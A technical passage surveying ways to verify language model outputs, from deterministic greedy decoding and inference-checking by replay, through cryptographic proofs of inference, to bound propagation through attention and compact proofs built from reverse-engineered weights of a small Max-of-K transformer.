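An attacker would have to plant these sums, so ordinary trained networks may not behave this way, but the experiment shows that a proof about the exact network can't rule out an attack on the deployed one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already reported such failures in two verifiers, though Szász and colleagues note that that attack worked only when the verifier and the program used different precision.

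A greedy token is still repeatable if its margin is large enough. Suppose every logit the program computes is within δ of its exact value, whatever the order of addition, and the exact margin z_1 − z_2 is more than 2δ. Then the computed logit of the best token is at least z_1 − δ, and every other computed logit is at most z_2 + δ, which is smaller, so the program picks the best token. If this holds at every step of the exact greedy text, the program must output that text, since it picks the correct next token after each prefix. Any two machines whose logits stay within δ of the exact values then produce the same text, even if all their logits differ in the last digits.

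The difficulty is proving a small δ. For a sum of n products w_i·h_i, a standard worst-case bound on the rounding error, valid for every order, is roughly

n · u · (sum over i of |w_i·h_i|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With n = 4,096 and FP32 arithmetic, u is 2^-24 and the bound is 1/4,096 of the sum of absolute values. If the hardware also rounded every partial sum to BF16, u would be 2^-8 and the bound 16 times that sum, which is useless. Storing only the final logit in BF16 adds an error of up to 0.0625 if the logit is between 16 and 32, so that step alone requires a margin above 0.125. And all of this treats the vector h as exact, whereas its entries carry errors from every layer below.

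Where Du and colleagues found agreement, the median margin was 5.9, which is large enough for a proof to use a fairly loose bound. They also found exact ties, which leave no room for error, so proofs about those steps have to follow the program's own arithmetic. Szász and colleagues expect interval methods to be sound for a deployed network if the environment is deterministic and the verifier reproduces its precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Theorems about whole families of transformers need a similar condition. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, state that their results carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic if the order of evaluation is fixed and deterministic.

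### Checking that a text is the greedy output

Checking that a finished text is the greedy output takes a single forward pass, whereas generating it takes one pass per token. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but the GPU does it more efficiently when it can process all positions in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking has 3 to 5 times the throughput of generation in practice, while Gond and colleagues put the advantage at one to two orders of magnitude.

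Processing all positions at once can also change the order of addition. Qin and colleagues compared the logits from generation with those from a single pass and found that vLLM's default mode gave identical bits at only 53 of 384 positions for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 of 384 for Gemma3-4B. The argmax is usually still the same when the bits differ, but it may change at a near-tie. A checker that requires exact agreement will therefore reject some honest texts, unless the server is guaranteed to produce the same bits in both modes, as Vosti is.

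Karvonen and colleagues handle this by measuring how large each disagreement is. For greedy text, a token's score is the checker's highest logit minus its logit for the token the provider chose. The score is zero when they agree, small when rounding flipped a near-tie, and usually large when the provider ran a different model. The checker caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on different hardware.

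The same method works for sampled text if both sides use the same random seed. Many servers sample by adding random noise to the logits and taking the argmax, so fixing the seed fixes the noise and makes sampling as deterministic as greedy decoding. Karvonen and colleagues tested this case on three models, with about a million tokens per configuration, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the stored keys and values was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B came from a mix of hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

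This check gives statistical evidence about how a provider runs its model, but much weaker evidence about a single text. It accepts any text in which each token scores close enough to the top-scoring one, so a dishonest provider could pick whichever token it prefers at each near-tie. Still, the check already works for open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues sent greedy queries to outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B and replayed the answers on their own copy of the model.

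The greedy version of the check needs the model's weights and an interface that accepts temperature zero. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can take the argmax of its logits. Customers of a closed model can use only the decoding settings the provider offers, and they can't replay the text because they don't have the weights.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a closed model's output without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. It then sends with each output a proof that those weights produce that output from the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. The proof doesn't show whether the text is true or harmless.

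Such proofs are possible because checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. To check that C = AB for three n-by-n matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes about n² multiplications, while computing AB by the ordinary method takes about n³. If the entries are whole numbers modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks extend such random checks to the whole network and to weights that the verifier never receives.

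Arithmetic modulo a prime is exact, so the order of addition has no effect. The price is that the network has to be rewritten in whole numbers, and its non-linear functions need either an approximation or an exact rounding rule. *Sable* (2026) takes the second route and fixes every rounding, so its proofs are about one precisely defined function. It compares the proving times of several systems, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token:

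| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | A100 GPU | 30.2 | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | a large mixture of experts | H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | 0.56 per active parameter | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | a newer GPU than the A100 | 0.48 to 0.75 | no |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable's range comes to about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, or 15 to 24 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens. Sable's improvement over zkLLM is partly due to its GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores.

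Older estimates of proving time were much higher. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a text of 2,000 tokens. The calculation multiplies 803 seconds, the time to prove one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter model, by 2,000. But at 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token, 803 seconds corresponds to about 2,045 tokens, so one pass evidently covered a whole text of that length. Since one pass is enough to check every position, the proof would take about 13 minutes.

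Verifying a proof is much faster than producing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The paper's own protocol commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The customer checks these in 12 milliseconds, but the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and one check can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

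Proofs are also possible without a GPU, at least for small models. *Sable* cites a system, zkGPT, that takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU to prove a run of the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019), for an unstated number of tokens. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) uses a different proof system, which took 104 seconds on 32 CPU threads to prove 16 tokens from the same model and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. The time rose only about 1.8-fold when the text grew from 4 tokens to 32, so most of the time at these lengths doesn't depend on the length of the text, and proving one long text takes much less time per token than proving many short ones.

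## Layer-by-layer bounds on which token is chosen

Running the model on a single prompt shows which token greedy decoding picks. When a set of prompts is too large to run one by one, a verifier has to bound the logits for the whole set at once. The last layer is the easiest place to start, because the verifier can determine exactly which tokens can have the highest logit there.

### Tokens that can never win

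Suppose a model has no constants b, its hidden vectors have two entries, and its last matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), one for each of the four tokens in its vocabulary. For the hidden vector h = (h1, h2), the logits are h1, h2, −h1 − h2 and 0. The first three add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and exceeds the fourth. At h = (0, 0) all four tie, and if ties go to the smallest index, the first token is chosen. Greedy decoding with this rule therefore never outputs the fourth token.

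Sampling can still output this token, as it can any other. At temperature 1, its probability is 1/4 at h = (0, 0) and 0.20 at h = (1, 0), where the first token's probability is 0.53.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Here it is a triangle, and (0, 0) lies inside it. In a model without constants, a token can win outright for some h exactly when its row is a corner of the hull. A corner lies further out than all the other points in some direction, and an h that points in this direction gives the corner's token the highest logit. A row that is not a corner is a weighted average of other rows, so the certificate from the first section applies. For (0, 0), the weights are one third each.

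Adding constants to the scores can change this. If the fourth token gets the constant 0.5, it wins wherever h1, h2 and −h1 − h2 are all below 0.5, which is a small triangle around the origin. The token can then win, but only if the network produces an h inside that triangle.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described these unreachable tokens in 2020 and found evidence of them in small language models. Their test did not handle constants and could miss cases. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) compared the test with an exact method on ten dimensions and reported that it found 68% of the tokens the exact method found. The paper also reported that the effect began to fade as the dimension rose to 200.

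Grivas and colleagues call such tokens unargmaxable and give an exact test. For a token t, they look for a vector h that satisfies

(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

Every condition is linear in h, so this is a linear program, and reliable solvers exist for such problems. Their version looks for the largest ball that fits inside the region where t wins, with every entry of h between −100 and 100. If the solver finds a ball, its centre is a vector for which t wins, and if none exists, t never wins within that range.

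Without the limit on the range, the theory of linear inequalities guarantees that either t wins outright for some vector h, or some weighted average of the other rows equals w_t and the same weighted average of their constants is at least b_t, but not both. A search for such averages can therefore identify every token that can never win outright when only the last layer is considered.

The linear program is too slow to run for every token, so Grivas and colleagues first try a quick search for an h at which token t wins. The search starts with h = w_t. If another token i wins there, the search reflects h across the plane on which t and i tie, then checks again, for up to 2,500 steps. Finding such an h proves that t can win. They run the linear program only if the search fails, because a failed search doesn't prove that t can't win.

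Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the seven language models they checked, which included BERT and GPT-2, and the quick search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models with 512-dimensional hidden vectors. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and encoding artifacts, and only two were word stems. Translation systems usually keep several candidate texts instead of decoding greedily, and Grivas and colleagues left open whether unargmaxable tokens matter there. The number of tokens left for the linear program also depended on chance, with 8, 3 and 366 left in three models that differed only in their random starting weights.

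For recent models, the evidence is indirect but supports the same conclusion. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the small dimension of h need not restrict which token comes first. Two dimensions are enough if all the rows lie on a circle, because each row is then a corner. This shows that suitable rows exist, but training might not find them. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) adds that in high dimensions even random points are likely to all be corners, although they far outnumber the dimensions. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random last matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

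Finlayson and colleagues also ran linear programs on a current model, Olmo 3 8B, to test whether its last matrix allows a given ranking of tokens. Each program took two to three minutes. At that speed, running one for each of the model's 100,352 tokens would take five to seven months, so a full count would depend on the quick search to handle most of the vocabulary.

All these tests let h be any vector, so they can prove that a token never appears but not that some prompt produces it. They also don't show which token greedy decoding chooses on a particular set of prompts.

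### The margin certificate

Suppose the model has run on one prompt, giving the hidden vector h0 and the winning token a. Other prompts in the set give other vectors h. For any rival token c,

(z_a − z_c at h) = (z_a − z_c at h0) + (w_a − w_c) · (h − h0)

The last term is at least −‖w_a − w_c‖ · ‖h − h0‖, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. So a's logit stays higher than c's as long as ‖w_a − w_c‖ · ‖h − h0‖ is smaller than the gap between the two logits at h0. If the gap is 1.2 and ‖w_a − w_c‖ is 0.8, then a's logit is higher than c's for every h at a distance of less than 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 from h0.

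The token cannot change if this holds for every rival, not just the runner-up. A token that trails by 2.0 can have a smaller radius than one that trails by 1.2. If the first token's row differs from w_a by a vector of length 2.5, its radius is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. The certified radius is the smallest radius among all rivals in the vocabulary.

This certificate is exact for a ball around h0, because the gap divided by the length of w_a − w_c is the distance from h0 to the plane where the two tokens tie. But the vectors that a set of prompts produces don't fill a ball, and a shift at right angles to w_a − w_c leaves the gap between a and c unchanged. A verifier that uses the shape of the reachable set can therefore prove more than one that uses only its radius.

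The same argument can produce test problems with known answers, which verification competitions usually lack. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) does this for linear attention, a variant without softmax. It considers positions where one key outweighs all others combined by a large factor, bounds how far the attention output can drift, and compares that bound with the classifier's margin.

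The verifier still has to bound ‖h − h0‖ for every prompt in the set, which requires going through all the layers below.

### Bounds through a feed-forward layer

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network by a lower and an upper bound and carries the bounds forward. Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

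Interval propagation can give loose bounds because it bounds each term of a sum separately. Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the output always equals the larger of x1 and x2. The two terms can't both be 1, since the first is 1 only when x2 is 0 and the second only when x2 is 1.

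Linear bound propagation reduces this error by writing each bound as a linear function of the inputs. For u between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) is at most (u + 1)/2. The second term equals x2, because x2 is never negative. The output is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2. Part of the x2 cancels, leaving (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5.

Splitting the inputs into two cases removes the rest of the error. If x1 ≥ x2, the first term is x1 − x2 and the output is x1. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the output is x2. The bound is 1 in both cases. Branch-and-bound verifiers, which split this way, can be complete for ReLU networks, but each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases.

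### Bounds through an attention head

Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Since (q − q_L)(k_U − k) can't be negative, multiplying out gives one upper bound that is linear in q and k:

qk ≤ k_U · q + q_L · k − q_L · k_U

Swapping the roles of the ends gives another:

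qk ≤ k_L · q + q_U · k − q_U · k_L

Each bound is a plane above the curved surface qk. The first bound exceeds the true product by (q − q_L)(k_U − k), so its error is at most the product of the widths of the q and k ranges. Halving both ranges cuts the worst error to a quarter. A score in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 such products, and their errors add up.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) observe in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that an influential earlier method always used the first plane. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid upper bound, so a verifier can choose a weight α between 0 and 1 to suit each product. Lower bounds work the same way.

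For the softmax, the largest possible weight on a position comes from its own highest score and everyone else's lowest, and the smallest from the reverse:

a_j ≤ 1 / (1 + sum over l ≠ j of exp(l's lowest score − j's highest score))

This example combines all the steps in a small attention head that reads two positions and computes its output at the second. The token at the second position varies along a line, described by a number x between −0.5 and 0.5. Its query is 1 + x, its key is 1 − x and its value is 1 + x. The first position has key 0 and value 0. The second position's score is therefore (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x², and the first position's score is 0.

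| Quantity | True range | Intervals | First plane only | Average of both planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of second position | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Its attention weight | 0.679 to 0.731 | 0.562 to 0.905 | 0.679 to 0.852 | 0.679 to 0.777 |
| Output of the head | 0.340 to 1.019 | 0.281 to 1.357 | 0.340 to 1.278 | 0.340 to 1.166 |

Intervals treat the query and the key as if both could be 1.5, which gives a score of 2.25. With the given numbers, the first plane becomes 1.25 + x and the second 1.25 − x. Their average is the constant 1.25, because x cancels. (The table turns the score bounds into plain numbers before the softmax to keep the arithmetic short. A linear verifier would keep expressions in x all the way through.)

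The last row contains a further error. The weight is largest at x = 0 and the value is largest at x = 0.5, but the bound multiplies the two maxima as though one input produced both.

Let the logit of a rival token equal the output of this head, and let the chosen token have the constant logit 1.1. The chosen token's logit is always higher, since the output never exceeds 1.019, but none of the three methods proves it. If the verifier treats negative and positive x separately and picks the better plane for each, it can prove that the score is at most 1 in both halves. The output is then at most 0.731 × 1 = 0.731 for negative x and 0.731 × 1.5 = 1.097 for positive x. Both bounds are below 1.1, so the proof succeeds.

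### Where the looseness comes from

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) attributes the difficulty of bounding attention to the product of query and key, not the softmax. If the scores can vary independently within known intervals and the values are fixed, the exact worst case is easy to find by sorting the positions by value, setting the scores above a cut-off to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and trying each cut-off. According to Ataei, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) proves that no tighter bound is possible from the score intervals alone.

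If the query is fixed, Ataei's method computes the exact worst case of a head in polynomial time, taking a median of 0.13 seconds per head for GPT-2 small. If the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every head whose score varies by between 1.12 and 2. In a decoder-only model, leaving the last token of the prompt unchanged fixes the query at the last position only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at that position depends on the earlier tokens, so the query usually varies along with the keys, which is the NP-hard case.

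Ataei also explains that bounding one operation at a time is loose because, apart from the linear part of the change, it adds up the worst cases of the separate operations, even though each may need a different input. Interval bounds can overestimate by a fixed fraction of the output's true movement, however small the perturbation. Ataei's certificate treats the weights and the tokens as coupled. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so its relative error approaches zero as the perturbation gets smaller.

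Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. Consider the vector (x, −x) with x between 0.01 and 1. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is x, so the normalised vector is (1, −1) for every x if we ignore the constant. Interval propagation treats the first entry and the standard deviation as separate numbers between 0.01 and 1, so its bounds on the first normalised entry are 0.01 and 100. Linear bounds are tighter but still depend on keeping the standard deviation well away from zero.

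The output ranges of one layer are the input ranges of the next, so these errors compound. If every layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 11 times too wide after 6 layers and 130 times after 12. The softmax limits this growth somewhat, because attention weights never exceed 1 and a head's output is always an average of its values. But the ranges of the values keep growing with depth.

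### What verifiers have certified

Most work on verifying transformers is about robustness, meaning that the model's top answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original. Shi and colleagues published the first linear bounds for self-attention in 2020. In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues introduced a faster and more precise method based on zonotopes, shapes that represent how errors in different numbers are linked. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, class both methods as incomplete.

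In 2026, Liu and colleagues built on the bounds of Shi and colleagues. They tested ten models with 140 tasks each. The models are sentiment classifiers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers of width 512, plus TinyBERT, a compressed language model with 4 layers. The input set contains every sentence that results from moving one word's vector by at most ε, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. The verifier searches for the largest ε for which it can prove that the sentiment label stays the same.

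One version uses a simple rule to pick one of the two planes for each product. The other adjusts all the weights α by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin. On movie-review sentences, using two A6000 GPUs, the average times to find the largest ε for one task were as follows.

| Model | Bounds of Shi and colleagues | Rule | Optimised α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
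| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

With one layer, all three methods certified roughly the same ε. With six, the optimised version certified an ε up to 3.6 times as large as the older bounds did, and the rule up to 1.8 times as large. This is consistent with errors compounding with depth, since a better bound on each product matters more when more layers follow. However, the rule sometimes did worse than the older bounds.

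These models differ greatly from a chatbot's, with two output classes instead of tens of thousands of tokens. The standard models also use a simplified normalisation that skips the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors of real words. A certificate can therefore cover infinitely many inputs, almost none of which a user could type.

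If only one token changes, brute force is often better than bounds. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000 possible replacements at one position, and running a small model on all of them gives an exact answer. Bounds become necessary when several positions change at once, because ten positions with eight candidates each give about a billion prompts. Ataei handles such lists exactly for a single attention head, with work that grows with the number of pairs of query and key candidates, not with the number of combinations. This works directly in the first layer, where the inputs are vectors from a known list, but deeper layers receive mixtures of vectors.

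Ataei's experiments use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. They perturb the normalised vectors that a head reads and bound that head's output along a chosen direction, which can be the difference between two tokens' rows in the last matrix. With the query fixed, the bound was tighter than those from two standard linear methods on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a varying query, the median time per problem on four processor threads was 22 seconds for 5 positions and 382 seconds for 13. The result covers one head's direct contribution to the margin, with the scale of the final normalisation held constant. It doesn't certify the next token, because it doesn't cover the other heads or how later layers process this head's output.

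Rounding errors can also make the verifier's own bounds invalid. In an early run, Ataei's solver returned an incorrect upper bound in 230 of 60,154 cases, one that was below a value the relaxed problem reaches. The final method therefore recomputes a valid bound from the solver's approximate solution and adds an allowance for rounding errors.

Neither set of experiments comes close to proving that a current large model picks the same next token across a varied set of prompts. The methods fail mainly because they bound each operation, or each head, without taking into account what the network computes as a whole. A proof that uses the algorithm a network has learned may give tighter bounds.

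### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

The certificate would be much simpler if a single number bounded the whole network's sensitivity. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input, wherever the input starts. If the map from input vectors to h had such a constant, the margin certificate would not need bound propagation, because the input could safely move by up to the certified radius divided by K.

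Standard attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Consider three positions that hold the numbers t, −t and x. The head computes its output at the third, and every query, key and value is simply the number itself. The scores are xt, −xt and x², so the output is

(t · exp(xt) − t · exp(−xt) + x · exp(x²)) / (exp(xt) + exp(−xt) + exp(x²))

At x = 0, the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's rate of change there is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 100, moving x from 0 to 0.1 shifts nearly all the attention to the first position and raises the output from 0 to almost 100. For any K, a large enough t violates the bound.

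This happens because the factor t enters twice, once when the score multiplies x by the key and again when the weight multiplies the value. The softmax isn't responsible, since Ataei proves that the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and the smallest change in the scores, for any number of positions.

The constant is finite again if the inputs are bounded. If t can't exceed R in size, the rate at x = 0 is at most (2R² + 1)/3. Real models have such a bound, because a finite vocabulary has only finitely many embeddings and layer normalisation limits the length of every vector that attention reads. Before the learned scaling, a normalised vector with d entries has length at most √d, about 27.7 for the 768 entries in GPT-2 small.

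The resulting constant is too large to be useful. Suppose the weight matrices don't lengthen any vector, and the scores are divided by 8, as in GPT-2. Then a small change to the query can move a head's output up to 768/8 = 96 times as far. Multiplying this worst-case factor across 12 layers gives about 6 × 10^23, before counting the other parts of the network. Dividing any realistic margin by that number leaves almost nothing, so verifiers compute separate bounds around each prompt instead.

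### One next token and a whole text

A margin certificate over a set of prompts proves that every prompt in the set leads to the same next token. The prompts usually have the same length so that their positions match.

To certify a whole text, the verifier has to prove which token is chosen at every step. Once it has proved that every prompt in the set leads to token a, it can append a to all of them and bound the next forward pass over the extended set. If it succeeds at every step up to the end-of-text token, all the prompts produce the same text. If one step fails, the argument stops there, and only the tokens before it are certified. If each step had an independent 99% chance of succeeding, a 200-token text would be fully certified only about 13% of the time.

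Verification can fail because the model's output really does change. Two phrasings of a question may lead to "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which are equally good answers but differ in the first token. A verifier must then follow several continuations or prove a weaker property than identical wording.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the space of possible hidden vectors into regions according to the most likely next token, then subdivides it according to the next two tokens, the next three, and so on. The regions shrink exponentially with the number of tokens, so a set of prompts that fits well inside the region for one token will usually span many regions for a long text. When it does, even tighter bounds cannot prove that every prompt in the set produces the same text.

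## Proofs built from reverse-engineered weights

Bound propagation uses a network's architecture and its weights, but not the algorithm that the weights carry out. A proof that follows this algorithm can skip most of the cases. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such algorithms from trained networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to prove how often a small transformer picks the right token over all its possible inputs, without running it on all of them. (Jason Gross, who led this work, is not the Gross behind LLMchecker.)

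### Proof length and tightness

The theorems have the form "the accuracy of this model is at least b", where accuracy is the fraction of all inputs on which the right answer has the highest logit. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, returns a number no larger than that model's accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on this model's weights.

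The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound b by the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero gives a very short but useless proof. Running the model on every input gives a tightness of 1, but the proof is the longest.

The theorem holds even if the interpretation of the model is wrong. The interpretation only determines which parts of the network the program simplifies, and the program subtracts the worst possible effect of each simplification. A wrong interpretation therefore leads to a weak bound.

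### How the transformer finds a maximum

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The model has one layer with a single attention head, vectors with 32 entries, no feed-forward part and no normalisation, so it has about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

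The attention scores depend almost entirely on the number being read. They rise by about 1.24 when that number increases by 1, whatever the last number in the input is. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, 41 gets e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much weight as 40.

The head then copies what it reads. Reading a number raises that number's own logit most, and the other logits get about 21.7 less on average. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs. The last number also affects the logits without going through the attention head, but typically by only about 2.5.

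With these averages, the input 10, 41, 40, 12 gives a weight of 0.775 on 41, 0.225 on 40, and practically zero on the other two. The logit of 41 leads that of 40 by about 21.7 × (0.775 − 0.225) = 11.9, which is too much for a typical direct contribution to reverse. For the input 41, 40, 40, 40, the weight on 41 falls to 0.534 and its logit lead falls to 1.5, so the direct contribution could change the answer.

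The model outputs the argmax of its logits, so the output is right exactly when the right number's logit is larger than each of the other 63. The program therefore needs only an upper bound on each wrong number's logit minus the right number's logit. As with the margin certificate, a bound just below zero is as good as one far below. The program counts an input as correct if it can prove all 63 differences negative, and as wrong otherwise. The proved accuracy b is the share of inputs it counts as correct.

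### Replacing enumeration with worst cases

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 10^14 operations. A much shorter proof uses the form of the softmax. Let m be the largest number in the input and t a wrong answer. Write s_i for the attention score of position i, c_i for how much more the number there adds to t's logit than to m's when the head reads it, and D for the same difference in the direct contribution. Then

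z_t − z_m = (sum over i of e^(s_i) · (c_i + D)) / (sum over i of e^(s_i))

The denominator is positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters, and the numerator is a sum with one term per position. Replacing every number other than the maximum and the last one by whichever of them has the largest term can only increase this sum. So if the model is right on 10, 10, 41, 12 and on 23, 23, 41, 12, it must also be right on 10, 23, 41, 12. (The order of the numbers has a small effect on the terms, and the program assumes the worst order.)

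The program therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The number of such cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

To run in less than cubic time, the program must ignore more of the connections between parts of the network. It uses a single worst-case copying effect for all numbers well below the maximum, which loses little precision because those numbers get little attention. It also replaces the direct contribution with its worst value over all possible last numbers. Some versions simplify the 64-by-64 table of attention scores to a rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This approximation is good because the table's largest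 component is about 620 times the next.

As in interval propagation, bounding parts separately can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose a logit lead is f + g, with f = −y and g = y + 0.1z, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The separate minima are −1 and 0, which add up to −1, although f + g never falls below 0. If the program first moves the average of g over z, which is y + 0.05, from g to f, the minima become 0.05 and −0.05, which add up to the true minimum of 0. In the sub-cubic proof, this trick raises the proved accuracy from 35% to 70%.

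Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof. They trained another 604 models, covering K = 5, 10 and 20. The table gives averages over 151 models for each K.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Proved accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Proved accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% | 3.6 × 10^44 | infeasible (sampling suggests 99.5%) |
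| Cubic | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% | 5.4 × 10^8 | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% | 1.7 × 10^7 | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% | 1.7 × 10^7 | 48.6% |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one attention scores | 4.2 × 10^6 | 67.5% | 1.7 × 10^7 | 54.7% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest bound on attention scores | 2.1 × 10^6 | 31.6% | 1.7 × 10^7 | 32.2% |

The main evidence for the method comes from K = 20, where brute force would take about 2^70 times as much compute as training GPT-3 and the cubic proof takes under two minutes. The sub-cubic proofs are less convincing for models this small. At K = 4 they use about 16 times less compute than the cubic proof but lose at least a quarter of the proved accuracy. The rank-one version takes no less compute than the plain one, because its advantage only appears in larger models.

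A tighter bound can also indicate a better explanation. Among proofs of the same length that use the rank-one approximation, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to rank one, although closeness to rank one explained only about 40% of the variation even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other means.

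### Structureless errors

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. The rank-one approximation of the whole product has a small error, but computing the product first takes operations that would lengthen the proof. An alternative is to approximate each matrix and then multiply the approximations. Each approximation leaves a small remainder with no visible pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, and the proof has to assume that the remainders combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy was trivial.

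The gap can arise when remainders are added. If 1,024 remainders of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.32 in size, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for 10.24, which is 32 times as much. As in bound propagation, such losses multiply from one step to the next.

In the Max-of-K model, a verifier can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices together. A deep network has non-linear functions between its matrices, so a verifier can't reduce its layers to a single product. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough to make proofs about deep networks short, because the missing information would be about noise rather than an undiscovered algorithm.

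They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, which still requires multiplying out its matrices.

### Group operations and modular addition

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a pair of rearrangements of five objects, and the correct output is the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 input pairs.

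Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly. Because the algorithm is symmetric, the right answer's logit leads its closest rival's by the same amount on every input pair, so the verifier can compute this lead with one forward pass. It then bounds, for each pair, how much smaller the lead could be in the real network. The argmax is correct wherever this bound is smaller than the idealised lead.

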